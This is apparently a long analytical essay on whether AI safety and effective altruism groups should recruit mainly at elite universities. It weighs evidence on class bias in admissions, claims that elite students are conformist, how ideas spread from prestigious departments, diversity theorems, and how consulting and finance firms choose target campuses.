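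Timing is a harder problem for recruiters who expect dangerous AI within a decade or so, because a student of twenty may not reach high office until the 2050s. CEA discounted the future at 20% a year when it valued its recruits. At that rate, influence in five years is worth 40% of the same influence today, and influence in 25 years is worth about 1%. This implies that recruiters should care much more about who becomes a congressional aide at 25 than about who becomes a senator at 50. Recruiting graduate students or people in mid-career might work even better.

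The complaint that this is undemocratic is strongest where a private funder pays public staff. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, compared Horizon to a foundation that quietly placed a pro-Israel lobby's foreign policy experts in congressional offices, and called for full disclosure. The senators' offices answered that elected members make the decisions. Companies also spend heavily to influence the same people. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, on AI and all other issues, according to Transformer. This spending makes Horizon less unusual, but it doesn't answer Skaggs's objection, because lobbyists don't work on a senator's staff.

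Horizon's best defence is that its fellows disagree with one another, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. But the more the fellows disagree, the less a funder who wants particular policies should expect from them.

Congress could remove much of the difficulty by hiring its own experts. Until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. One advocate of reviving it thinks an equivalent would now need about $100 million. Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

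## Does the strategy filter by social class?

Children from the richest 1% of American families make up about 16% of students at Ivy-Plus colleges, according to Chetty and colleagues. *Income Segregation and Intergenerational Mobility Across Colleges in the United States* (2020) found that, among people born in the early 1980s, these colleges took more students from the richest 1% than from the bottom half by income. An AI safety group at Harvard or Stanford recruits from a population like this, even if its organisers never think about class.

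Rich students are so common at Ivy-Plus colleges both because they are better prepared when they apply and because colleges prefer them to equally well-prepared applicants. The richest 1% of families produce 7.3% of the students whose SAT or ACT scores match those of current Ivy-Plus students, so they are overrepresented about sevenfold before any college reads an application. Their share roughly doubles, to 15.8%, among students who enrol. For the very rich, preparation therefore seems to make more difference than admission. But Chetty and colleagues point out that coaching and retaking the tests may push rich students' scores above their real promise, in which case these numbers understate the colleges' favouritism.

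The gap is still large among students with equal scores. At the 99th percentile (1510 on the SAT or 34 on the ACT), more than 30% of students from families in the top 1% by income attended an Ivy-Plus college, compared with 10% of students from middle-class families. A chart from Opportunity Insights, the research group that Chetty directs, defines the top 1% as families with incomes above $611,000 and the middle class as families with incomes of $91,000 to $114,000. These middle-class families have higher incomes than 70% of the country, but are in the middle of the range for applicants to these colleges.

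Students from the poorest 40% of families attended elite universities slightly more often than middle-class students with the same scores. The main obstacle for poor children seems to be getting a high enough score.

### Alumni, athletes and private schools

A typical Ivy-Plus class has about 1,650 students, of whom 261 come from the top 1%. If rich students attended at the same rate as middle-class students with the same scores, there would be 93. Chetty and colleagues traced the other 168 to five causes.

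| Cause | Extra students from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Preference for alumni's children | 52 |
| Higher non-academic ratings | 35 |
| Recruitment of athletes | 27 |
| Rich students apply more often | 34 |
| Rich students accept offers more often | 20 |

The colleges' own decisions account for the first three rows, or 114 students.

Alumni's children from families in the top 1% of income were five times as likely to get in as the average applicant with similar credentials, and those from families below the 90th percentile were three times as likely. They had hardly any advantage at Ivy-Plus colleges that their parents didn't attend, which suggests that they weren't simply stronger applicants in ways that the files don't record.

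Admissions officers rate applicants separately on academic and non-academic qualities, such as leadership and activities outside class. At equal test scores, rich applicants got no better academic ratings, but applicants from the richest 0.1% of families were 1.4 times as likely as those from the bottom 99% to get a high non-academic rating. Much of this gap depends on the high school. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as applicants with the same scores from public schools in affluent areas, partly because their teachers and counsellors wrote more enthusiastic letters.

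Recruited athletes made up 13% of the students whom colleges admitted from the top 1%, and 5% of those from the bottom 60%.

After accounting for which college people attended, Chetty and colleagues found that athletes, alumni's children and applicants with high non-academic ratings were no more successful later than comparable applicants, and sometimes less. Test scores and academic ratings did predict later success well. The colleges' preference for rich applicants therefore doesn't help someone recruiting for talent.

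It lowers the density of talent less than one might expect, though. The comparison holds test scores equal, so the extra rich students score about as well as the middle-class students who would have taken their places. Chetty and colleagues simulated a college that ended all three advantages and filled the places with students in the same range of scores. Each class gained about 145 students from outside the richest 5% of families. An organiser at that college would meet equally high-scoring students from a wider range of backgrounds, including those 145, who currently attend other colleges.

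### MIT and Berkeley

MIT was the only one of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges where attendance rates hardly varied with parents' income among students with the same test scores. This may be partly because MIT gives no preference to alumni's children. Caltech and Carnegie Mellon were similar exceptions among the other selective private universities. All three are strong in technical subjects, so recruiters looking for technical researchers would have good reason to go there anyway.

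At the selective public universities whose admissions files Chetty and colleagues obtained, including Berkeley, rich and poor applicants with the same scores had almost the same chance of admission. But public flagships received 62% more applications from the richest 1% than from middle-class students with the same scores, mostly because rich students were more likely to apply out of state. These students started college between 2010 and 2015, and Berkeley has since stopped considering test scores, so the results may not describe its students today.

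This weakens the class objection to the MIT group but not to the Harvard group, which has received a similar amount of money. At MIT the main filter is what happened to students before they applied.

### Oxford and Cambridge

British universities publish figures by type of school more readily than by parents' income. Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026) gives the latest school-type figures for British entrants.

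| Share of entrants | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, from state schools | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Cambridge, from state schools | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Oxford, from disadvantaged areas | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Cambridge, from disadvantaged areas | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Oxford, formerly eligible for free school meals | 5.3% | 6.6% |

Private schools teach about 6.4% of all pupils, so their share of Oxford's intake is roughly five times their share of the school population. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because private schools have a larger share of the pupils who stay on to take A-levels, the exams that British universities use for admission. The figures also combine the two filters. Private pupils tend to get better grades, and a table like this can't show whether Oxford would choose a private pupil over a state pupil with the same grades and entrance test result.

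School type is a crude measure of class, since some state pupils are from well-off families and attend selective grammar schools, and some private pupils are from poor families and have full scholarships. The share of students from disadvantaged areas is also crude, because it depends on how many neighbourhoods count as disadvantaged, and some well-off families live in them. Free school meals are a better guide to poverty. Oxford has improved on that measure since 2021, though its 2025 figure was down from 8.1% in 2024.

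Cambridge's previous access plan required 69.1% of students to come from state schools by 2024–25, but university representatives told an open meeting that the next plan would have no such formal target, according to the student newspaper Varsity. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge's state school intake falls again as target scrapped* (2025) reported a record fall in the state-school share for the 2024 admissions round. The share rose from 71% to 72.5% in 2025, so ending the target hasn't led to an obvious collapse, although one year is little evidence. Oxford introduced a new access plan in 2025–26 that aims to admit more students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

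### How many able students a campus search misses

Suppose 1,000 children from middle-class American families would reach the 99th percentile with the schooling that the richest children get, but only 500 actually do. (Both numbers are invented.) At the 10% rate that Chetty and colleagues found, 50 of those 500 attend an Ivy-Plus college. An organiser who recruits only at these colleges can't meet the other 950 children.

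| What changes | Middle-class students at Ivy-Plus colleges | Still elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 950 |
| They are as well prepared as the richest children | 100 | 900 |
| They attend at the same rate as the richest students with the same scores | 150 | 850 |
| Both | 300 | 700 |

Removing both filters would add 250 students. That is an upper limit, because these colleges don't have the places to take 30% of everyone with such scores. Even then, 700 of the 1,000 would study elsewhere, as most very rich students with the same scores do. A campus-only search misses most able students from ordinary families for reasons that have little to do with class, such as the small number of places.

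In this example, the decision to look at only twelve universities accounts for more lost talent than unfair admissions, which critics of elite recruitment sometimes treat as the main cause. Unfair admissions still matter more than unequal preparation. A recruiter who looked for high scorers wherever they studied could in principle reach all 500 of them. Anyone relying on test results would still miss the other 500, whose schools never prepared them to score that high.

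### American inventors

Alex Bell and colleagues looked for this earlier loss in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). They linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax records, and used New York City school records to see how childhood test scores related to later patents. Children from families in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

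Mathematics scores in third grade, when children are eight or nine, predicted fairly well who would go on to hold a patent. But differences in these scores explained less than a third of the gap in patenting between rich and poor children. Being among the best in the class at mathematics raised a rich child's chances of becoming an inventor much more than a poor child's.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since getting one takes money and often an employer's lawyers, and a test at age eight misses a good deal of ability. Still, talent alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Knowing someone who does the work also seems to matter, since children whose families moved to places with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and children tended to later patent in the same technologies as the people around them.

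If something similar happens with AI safety, a talk on alignment might change more careers at a university where nobody works on it than at MIT, where students will probably hear about it anyway. However, the study is about childhood, and a lack of contact may be harder to make up for at nineteen.

### The background of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked effective altruists whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend university. Overall, 17.2% were, including 20.5% of those living in Britain and 11.5% of those living in the United States.

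By comparison, 33% of American students in 2011–12 had parents who hadn't attended college, and about 15% of Harvard students do. On these numbers, effective altruists in America were slightly less likely than Harvard students to be first-generation students. If that is right, the choice of campuses can't be the whole explanation, because a movement that recruited evenly among Harvard students and nowhere else would have had a higher share of first-generation students. Something about the movement may put these students off, or they may have less time for it.

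The difference is small, though, and the comparison is rough. Some respondents living in America had studied in other countries, and most had left university, whereas Harvard's figure describes students. The survey had 2,166 valid responses from people who chose to take part, and Rethink Priorities warned that nobody knows how well they represent the movement. The survey also included a question about how often money or employment had been a major worry in childhood. Only a small minority answered "often" or "always", but there was no comparison group, and the answers probably depend on how anxious people are as well as on how poor they were.

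This evidence all concerns effective altruists in 2020, before most AI safety groups existed. AI safety researchers may be different, especially now that many of them come from computer science clubs with no connection to the movement. MATS compared its applicants by gender and race, but those are poor indicators of whether someone's parents went to university. Programmes that already collect application forms could learn a lot by adding questions about parents' education and about free school meals or the American equivalent.

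### The critics' case

In 2022, two organisers defended moderate elitism to other effective altruists. They argued that selective universities provide a baseline of competence, and that it helps to recruit people with some financial security, because a student with $50,000 of debt may be unable to spend several hours a week on a distant risk. They are probably right about the barrier, but if able students stay away because they need to earn money, a funder can pay them. One critic thought this would cost a tiny fraction of what the movement loses without them. Open Philanthropy did the opposite when it stopped paying undergraduate organisers.

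The same critic pointed out that Oxford and Cambridge discourage students from taking jobs during term, while an Oxford student on the maximum loan could still be £2,000 to £5,000 a year short. On this view, the universities select for students whose families can make up the difference. The critic also suggested that a student who got equally far without money would be the better recruit, because they had overcome more obstacles.

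The American admissions files offer little support for the idea that poorer applicants are academically stronger than rich applicants with the same test scores. The two groups received about the same academic ratings, although rich applicants' better-resourced schools may have hidden a difference by offering advanced courses and science fairs that raised their ratings. The idea is still plausible, and if it is true, it gives organisers a reason to favour first-generation students on their own campus.

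Another complaint was that people who have never needed help may judge badly how to help the world, overlooking serious problems or choosing poor solutions. Chetty and colleagues cite research showing that leaders' backgrounds affect their decisions, which gives the complaint some weight. It applies less to the mathematics of alignment, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who checks it. It applies more to governance, where someone has to decide which harms count and who pays to prevent them, and a group of people from rich families could easily misjudge how much a lost job matters.

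### What recruiters say in reply

Critics object that AI safety recruiters rely on Harvard's admissions policy and then add to its effects. Recruiters didn't create the inequality, and they have no say in whether Harvard favours its alumni's children. But their groups give a mentor, a travel grant and introductions to employers to students who have already benefited from a private school's counsellor, while an equally able student at a campus without a group gets none of these.

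Financial aid addresses a narrower objection, that poor students can't afford these colleges once admitted. This reply has some support, since rich students' higher rate of accepting offers accounted for only 20 of the 168 extra students, and most of that difference came from their greater use of early application rounds. Aid doesn't help a middle-class applicant whom the college has rejected or a child whose school doesn't teach calculus, and it doesn't pay for a summer of unpaid research.

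Other defenders say that recruiting at Harvard isn't a judgment of anyone's worth. They argue that lucky people can often do more for others, so it makes sense to ask them to. One defender, who hadn't attended an elite university, thought that the movement should keep looking for lucky people while making everyone else feel welcome. This is a good answer to the charge of snobbery, and it fits the argument from later influence.

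Conceding that Harvard students are lucky does not defend the research argument. That argument depends on ability, and a rich family improves a student's chances of attending Harvard more than it improves the student's academic record. A funder who accepts this has a reason to look for equally able people who weren't lucky. A better reply for a recruiter with little time is that able students are easier to find at Harvard than at most other places, though this reply doesn't address fairness.

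## Does elite selection favour conformity over originality?

Elite admissions may select for temperament as well as class. Critics say top universities prefer obedient students to original ones. That would be a serious drawback to recruiting there for AI safety, because the field has so many unsolved problems.

The charge combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Admissions offices reward compliance. A test would measure applicants' independence of mind, then compare those the colleges admitted with equally able applicants they rejected.
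- Elite campuses make students more alike. A test would follow the same students from entry to graduation, alongside similar students elsewhere.
- A field that recruits from a few campuses has shared blind spots. A test would look at the field's mistakes and who noticed them.

### Brooks and Deresiewicz

In *The Organization Kid*, a 2001 article for *The Atlantic*, David Brooks described Princeton students as bright, hard-working and strikingly deferential. A professor of international relations told him that students very rarely challenged anything a professor said. Students who wanted to disagree with one another apologised first.

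The Daily Princetonian (2001) noted that faculty members had given Brooks the names of these students. Professors may well recommend students who get on with them. Tooke (2001), in *Generating Folly*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, mocked the research as little more than a campus visit. That was unfair if Seattle Pacific University's *Engineered for Success* is right that Brooks spent four months on the project and interviewed about 100 students and 25 staff. But Brooks also cited national surveys in which teenagers across the country got on well with their parents and respected authority. If the whole generation had become more deferential, the deference of Princeton's students is weak evidence that its admissions favoured conformity. The Daily Princetonian (2002) reported that Brooks wavered on one of his main criticisms when he returned to the campus in 2002.

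William Deresiewicz, who taught at Yale, made a harsher case in his American Scholar essay *The Disadvantages of an Elite Education*. He argued that students get into elite colleges by earning an A in every class, however dull, and by collecting eight or ten activities. He thought they avoided risks because they had never failed and were terrified of failing. Two graduate students told him that their friends from Yale and Harvard had given up writing poetry within a year or two, while people from less prestigious colleges were still writing it. He thought some students end up at second-tier colleges because they worked hard only at what interested them. When he told a class that intellectual life requires solitude, one student asked if he meant they were all "really excellent sheep". He later titled his 2014 book *Excellent Sheep*.

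Greenberg (2014), in *White People Problems*, complained that almost all the evidence in Deresiewicz's book came from his own life or from conversations and emails, mostly with former students and people he met on lecture tours. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objected that Deresiewicz gave no reason to think Ivy League students were more timid than earlier students or students elsewhere. Pinker also checked the survey behind a claim about their misery and found that about half of students rated their emotional health above average, compared with more than 60% in 1985, but that those at private universities were more positive than those at public ones. Deresiewicz told Salon (2014) that he didn't mean to sort every student into sheep and non-sheep.

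Pinker agreed with part of the complaint, though. His own lectures were half empty a few weeks into each semester, because students were busy with the sort of activities that had got them into Harvard. He wanted admissions to rely much more on tests, and pointed out that teenagers with very high SAT scores had grown up to win recognition for novels, plays and paintings as well as science. This is good evidence that high scorers can be original, but it doesn't show that Harvard picks the original ones.

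Neither Brooks nor Deresiewicz measured creativity, risk-taking or independence, or compared admitted students with rejected ones. Chetty and colleagues found that high non-academic ratings didn't predict later success, which fits the suspicion that colleges overvalue long lists of activities. But they judged success by earnings, graduate schools and employers, and conformity may not hurt people on those measures.

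### If admissions do reward compliance

Elite colleges might still be the better place to recruit even if they strongly favour compliant students. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 20% of very able applicants are independent-minded, and that elite colleges admit 15% of these but 30% of the rest. Independent students would then make up 11% of the very able students at elite colleges and 23% of those at other colleges. If 40% of students at an elite college are very able, compared with 4% elsewhere, then 4.4% of its students are both very able and independent, against 0.9% at other colleges. The bias reduces the elite college's advantage from ten times to nearly five.

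A recruiter on an elite campus would still need a way to tell the two kinds of student apart. Brooks noticed that Princeton students eagerly joined and founded organisations, so attending a reading group may be a poor sign of interest in its subject.

### Do campuses make students alike?

Deresiewicz was struck by how similar everyone at Yale looked, but they may have been similar when they arrived. His account of would-be poets has a similar weakness, because those who gave up may have had more tempting alternatives. Fortune (2014) summarises his picture of a conveyor belt into Wall Street and consulting, but employers could narrow graduates' careers without changing how they think.

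The study of Harvard's partly random room assignments between the wars is a better test. High-status neighbours drew students from private schools towards clubs and finance, but not other students, so in that respect living together did not make students more alike.

### How ideas spread from prestigious departments

If a few universities supply most of a field's ideas, the whole field could come to share their blind spots. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examines this in computer science, using data on 5,032 professors at the 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. Eighteen departments had trained half of these professors.

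Morgan and colleagues searched the titles of 200,476 papers for five research topics and recorded when each topic first appeared in a department. In 88 of 241 cases (37%), the topic appeared because the department had hired someone who already worked on it. In 81% of those 88, the new professor had come from a more prestigious university. This is mostly because very few professors get jobs at universities more prestigious than the one where they trained.

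The team shuffled the paper titles to estimate how many of these events would occur by chance. For mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, hiring accounted for 48% of adoptions, against 21% expected by chance. Three other topics also showed a clear effect. Deep learning, the topic closest to AI safety, showed no clear effect (35% against 34%), perhaps because it was so popular that professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

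The main result comes from a simulation in which each department that adopts an idea gets one chance to pass it on through each professor it has trained. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, which represents the idea's quality. Good ideas spread widely from most departments, but mediocre ones spread much further if they start at prestigious departments. By the formula that Morgan and colleagues fitted, an idea from the middle of the prestige ranking needs a *p* about 6.6 times as high as one from the top tenth to spread equally far. Letting ideas also jump between departments at random helped the least prestigious departments a little but barely reduced the top departments' advantage.

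The model assumes that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere. If prestigious departments have better ideas, they deserve some of their advantage. The study also measures how far ideas travel, not how original they are. For a funder, the result partly supports recruiting at prestigious universities, because a recruit's good ideas would spread further from there, though mediocre ideas would too. This probably matters less in AI safety, where the most common kind of publication among MATS alumni was a post on a public forum.

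### Who produces novel work?

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, measured novelty directly by using software to find the main concepts in American doctoral theses. They counted a thesis as novel when it linked two concepts for the first time. According to Chemistry World, the data covered about 1.2 million doctoral recipients from 1977 to 2015, and the team inferred their gender and ethnicity from census and social security records. Students from underrepresented groups made new links at higher rates, but other researchers took up those links less often, and the work was less likely to lead to an academic post.

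*The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. The team scored 261,452 single-author papers, published by American scholars between 2000 and 2023, on how unexpected their combinations were given recent trends in science. Men's papers combined *concepts* in slightly more surprising ways, which is roughly the kind of novelty Hofstra and colleagues had measured. Women's papers combined more surprising *sources*, drawing on fields that rarely cite each other. Among equally innovative papers, women's appeared in less prestigious journals. The team guessed gender from first names and limited the main analysis to names that appeared white or Hispanic.

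Which group looks more original depends on the measure, and neither study compares universities. Women and Ohio State students are both outsiders in some sense, but it would be a stretch to conclude from this that Ohio State students have more original ideas than Harvard students. Still, both studies suggest that a recruiter who judges people by journals or academic posts will undervalue some unusual work.

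### Hong and Page's theorem

People who want a field to recruit more widely sometimes cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It states that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the best individual solvers.

In the model, everyone agrees on how good each solution is. A solver can start from any solution, improves it as far as they can, and then stops. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution further. No single solver can reach the best solution from every starting point, but whenever the group stops short of it, someone in the wider population could improve the group's solution.

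Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows where three people end up from each starting point.

| Starting solution | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 2.75 |

Ana does best alone, but two people who think exactly like her still average 3.5, because both get stuck at 3. Ben and Cal each do worse alone, but together they always reach 4. For example, starting from 1, Ben gets to 2, Cal gets from 2 to 3, and Ben gets from 3 to 4.

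In a large population with equal numbers of Anas, Bens and Cals, a recruiter who picks the ten best individuals gets ten Anas, who average 3.5. Ten people picked at random will include a Ben and at least one Ana or Cal about 98% of the time, and any such group reaches 4. The theorem generalises this example. With a large enough pool, the best performers are all copies of one person, while a big enough random group contains every way of thinking it needs.

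In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the published version of the theorem needed an extra condition, and argued that the corrected version was close to trivial. The assumptions guarantee that a group with enough different members never gets stuck, and that the group of top performers consists of identical members who do get stuck. Thompson also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations, which appeared to support the theorem, showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

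Thompson's criticism is a good reason not to treat the theorem as proof that a field should prefer diversity to ability. Ten MIT mathematicians do not all think alike, and in the example a recruiter who could see how people think would choose Ana and Ben, who also reach 4 every time. Still, a second person with the same methods adds little on a problem where the first is stuck.

Even that depends on people recognising an improvement. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress, so Cal might not accept that Ben's solution was better.

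### Shared blind spots

The worry about blind spots also applies to judgements, such as how dangerous a new system is. Suppose each of *n* researchers makes an estimate, their errors all vary equally, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average, as a multiple of one person's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

If the errors of a hundred researchers have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the group is only about as accurate as three researchers whose errors are independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the group about as accurate as nine, a bigger gain than any number of extra recruits could bring if the correlation stayed at 0.3.

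Nobody seems to know how large this correlation is in AI safety, or how much of it comes from where people studied. Researchers also read the same forums and apply to the same funder, and in 2022 groups at nine universities taught from one reading list. One participant in that year's debate about elitism argued that habits of discussion matter more than who takes part, since even a varied group will think alike if everyone reads the same material. Adding fifty campuses that teach the same course might therefore do little to make researchers' judgement more independent.

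Differences of discipline may matter more than differences of university. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) links disruptive research to teams that connect separate communities of knowledge. It suggests, speculatively, that these teams benefit from having to argue their way to a shared understanding, which also makes them slower. By that measure, a biologist and a mathematician who both come from MIT could be a more varied team than two computer scientists from different universities.

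### Driving away sceptics

Student groups can also lose independent thinkers through their own methods, as a student argued about effective altruism groups in a 2022 essay. Some organisers read their introductory talks from scripts and recorded private conversations in a database without asking. When one of the student's friends raised objections at the first session of a reading group, the organisers thanked him, didn't really answer, and built the later sessions on the claims he had disputed. The student also had the impression that many mathematicians at the university had dismissed the movement, and one friend there called it a cult.

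The essay blamed the way groups measured success. Organisers counted highly engaged members, and people who accept an argument quickly become engaged sooner than people who pick holes in it. If 30 of 100 students at an introductory talk are sceptical by temperament, and so are six of the ten who could do exceptional research, the count can mislead badly. A hard sell that wins over 20% of the others but no sceptics produces 14 members, with an average of 0.8 exceptional researchers among them. An open discussion that wins over 10% of everyone produces only ten members, but an average of one exceptional researcher. (These numbers are invented too.)

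The author accepted that seeking full commitment makes more sense in AI safety than in most areas, because one person working on the problem may be worth a hundred who merely find it interesting. But the author also thought the best safety researchers have unusually good judgement, so driving away sceptics would be especially harmful.

A long-standing organiser in Cambridge agreed with much of this. Of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed the organiser's team at a freshers' fair, the team overheard about ten groups of three calling effective altruism a cult. Another reader doubted that the opinions of a few eighteen-year-olds mattered much, and found it just as easy to imagine a sceptic who liked the movement and a follower who joined something else. This objection is fair because the essay relies on the author's own experience and a handful of friends. Other readers suggested lending books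 instead of giving them away, and running groups on a single problem, which students can join without adopting a whole identity.

CEA still sets its groups a target for highly engaged members. A similar target would create the same temptation at a large state university, and a scripted talk would probably put off the same kind of student. Moving to other campuses wouldn't fix these faults of method. They may do more damage on an elite campus, though, if more of the students they put off there could have done exceptional work.

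An organisation that supports many groups could tell the two problems apart by running both a scripted and an open version of its course at several elite and several ordinary universities, then asking everyone who dropped out why they left. The essay's author suggested offering such people pizza in return for their answers.

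## What has target-school recruiting shown in consulting, finance and technology?

Employers have recruited on American campuses since the Westinghouse Electric Company began doing so in the late 1800s. Consulting firms, banks and corporate law firms now spend heavily on it. Like an AI safety funder, they have limited staff time and know little about most students.

### How firms recruit

The most detailed account is Lauren Rivera's book *Pedigree: How Elite Students Get Elite Jobs* (2015). According to NYU Law, Rivera spent nine months observing recruitment events and hiring meetings, and interviewed staff at banks, law firms and consultancies. Each firm chose most of its recruits from a few "core" universities and relied much less on a list of "target" universities. Some firms spent a million dollars a year on recruiting at their core universities, according to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted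 Playing Field*. Rivera thought a prestigious firm's booth at a diversity job fair, by contrast, was probably just for show, Minding the Campus (2015) reports.

*Employer Screening Costs, Recruiting Strategies, and Labor Market Outcomes* (Weinstein, 2017) describes how firms recruit at the universities they target. The firm sets up a team of personnel staff and recent graduates of the university, who hold events during the term and return for first-round interviews. Students apply directly to the team, and every member rates each application. The members know the university, so they can take into account which courses are hard. Students at other universities apply through a general website, and in management consulting they seldom get a job that way. Many firms also choose early, through summer internships. Nearly all new lawyers at large American firms first spent a summer working at the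 firm.

Firms treat admission to a famous university as the main test of ability. One lawyer told Rivera that "number one people go to number one schools". When choosing among students at those universities, firms gave grades less weight than the right extracurricular activities, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Pedigree*. Favoring activities over grades looks like a poor way to find talent, since Chetty and colleagues found that academic ratings predicted later success and high non-academic ratings did not. But consulting firms and banks also want to impress their clients, and a Harvard degree may do that whether or not its holder is unusually able.

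### The cost of screening

Weinstein explains the preference for a few campuses by the cost of telling applicants apart. Suppose that reviewing one applicant costs c and that a fraction p of applicants could do the job well. If a firm expects z applicants and reviews them in random order until it finds a good one, it should expect to spend

c(1 − e^(−pz))/p

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one good student applies. With plenty of applicants, this chance is close to 1, so the cost is about c/p. A firm reviews about two applicants per hire if half of them are good, and about twenty if one in twenty is good.

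If screening were free, firms in this model would divide their recruiting among universities according to how many able students each one had. When screening costs money, the share of students who are able also matters, so firms favour a smaller university over a larger one with the same number of able students.

The model also implies that a university's neighbours affect its students' chances. Penn State and Texas A&M were about the same size and had similar proportions of students with high maths scores. But Penn State ranked 70th in its region on that measure, while Texas A&M ranked 28th in its own, because the East has so many selective universities. In 2012 the consulting firm Bain recruited at Texas A&M but not at Penn State.

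Weinstein found the same pattern across 39 prestigious finance and consulting firms and about 350 universities. A western university where 27% of students had high maths scores, such as the University of Texas at Austin, had about a 19% chance of attracting any given consulting firm. An eastern university needed 56%, the level at Tufts, for the same chance.

Able students at overlooked universities also earned less. A year after graduating, students who had scored 1400 on the SAT earned about 8% less if their university ranked 50 places lower in its region than one of similar size and quality. The gap was much smaller for students who had scored 1000, as would be expected if the cause is losing access to demanding employers. But the comparison is largely between the East and the rest of the country, so another regional difference could partly explain the gap.

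Weinstein then used the model to estimate what would happen in the East if screening cost nothing.

| University | Students with high maths scores | Jobs recruited for: now | Jobs: free screening | Pay premium: now | Premium: free screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 5% | 0 | 3 | 0% | 37% |
| Fordham | 14% | 6 | 14 | 2% | 37% |
| MIT | 86% | 72 | 51 | 45% | 37% |

The premium is an able graduate's extra pay for working in finance or consulting, as a share of the extra value they produce there. By these estimates, able students at New Hampshire and Fordham lose a lot to screening costs, while MIT's students gain a little because firms compete harder for them.

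Screening at less selective universities may cost even more than Weinstein calculated. If an able recruit produces an extra $50,000, the paper puts the cost per hire at Fordham at about $14,500. That figure seems to be based on only the 4.2 able applicants per job, but the formula should use all 30 or so. With 30, a firm reviews about seven people and spends nearly $32,000 per hire, compared with less than $4,000 at MIT.

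### Offices and old relationships

Firms also choose campuses for reasons unrelated to the students. *Firm Decisions and Variation across Universities in Access to High-Wage Jobs* (Weinstein, 2022) followed more than 70 banks and consulting firms from 2000 to 2013. After a firm opened an office, students at nearby universities became nearly four times as likely to have access to that firm on campus. When a firm closed an office, it became 45% less likely to recruit at the nearby university, according to the University of Illinois.

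Employers also choose universities out of habit. Their most common strategy by far is to return to universities where they already have relationships and have hired successfully, according to *The Top Strategies Employers Use to Ensure a Robust Candidate Pool*, a summary of a 2025 survey by NACE, an association of colleges and employers. A firm that has hired at Yale for thirty years will have many successful employees from Yale, even if it would have done equally well hiring elsewhere.

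### Class signals on a résumé

Rivera and András Tilcsik tested whether employers favour upper-class applicants over others with the same qualifications. They sent invented résumés to 316 law offices for summer positions. According to the NZ Herald, the applicants from privileged families had the surname Cabot, sailed, and liked polo and classical music, while the others had the surname Clark and had won an award for students on financial aid. All the applicants attended second-tier law schools, so that a famous school would not affect the result.

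The offices called back 16% of the upper-class men, 6% of the lower-class women, 4% of the upper-class women and 1% of the lower-class men. With about 80 résumés in each group, that is roughly 13 callbacks for upper-class men and nine for everyone else combined. The advantage of upper-class men is fairly clear, but the other three groups got too few callbacks to rank. Rivera and Tilcsik also surveyed 210 lawyers and interviewed 20 who hired for large firms (Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs* summarises the study). They attributed the women's results to lawyers expecting upper-class women to be less committed to a demanding career.

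All the applicants had the same level of education, so this bias adds to any that universities introduce through admissions, and recruiting at Ohio State as well as Harvard wouldn't remove it. Rivera recommends more standardised interviews, which an AI safety programme could adopt wherever it recruits. An organiser who chooses members after a friendly chat is probably more prone to this bias than a law firm with a formal process.

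### Google's claim about grades

Laszlo Bock, then head of personnel at Google, told the *New York Times* in 2013 that grades and test scores were worthless for hiring, apart from a slight correlation with performance among new graduates. He said that after two or three years, performance at Google was unrelated to performance at school. In his 2015 book *Work Rules!*, he wrote that the company had come to prefer a top student from a state university to an average one from the Ivy League.

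Bock didn't publish the data. Even if he was right about Google's employees, grades could still be useful for choosing among applicants, because Google had already selected the people he was comparing. AI safety programmes that study only the people they admit have the same problem.

The claim is more useful for judging people who already have a work record. A manager deciding whom to promote can look at three years of work instead of an old transcript, but a student group rarely has a comparable record for a first-year student.

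### How students come to want these jobs

*Career Funneling* (Binder, Davis and Bloom, 2016) found that most student demand for jobs at consulting firms and banks develops on campus, so these employers may not start with the advantage over AI safety groups that their popularity suggests. The researchers interviewed 56 students and recent graduates at Harvard and Stanford in 2013 and 2014. Only two had known much about finance when they arrived, and both had parents who worked on Wall Street. None had known anything about consulting. This is striking because the researchers found many of their interviewees through business and consulting clubs.

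Students learned about these jobs from friends and older students, and then from the firms' recruiting season. One Stanford graduate recalled that Bain held an information session on the first day of classes, and that applications to the three leading consulting firms were due about two weeks later. Firms paid the career centre for access to students, with gold, silver and platinum levels. The competition itself made the jobs attractive to students who were used to winning. One Harvard student admitted being sceptical of any firm that also recruited at state universities. A Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education gave up on training as a teacher because she felt she couldn't "just be a teacher" after Stanford.

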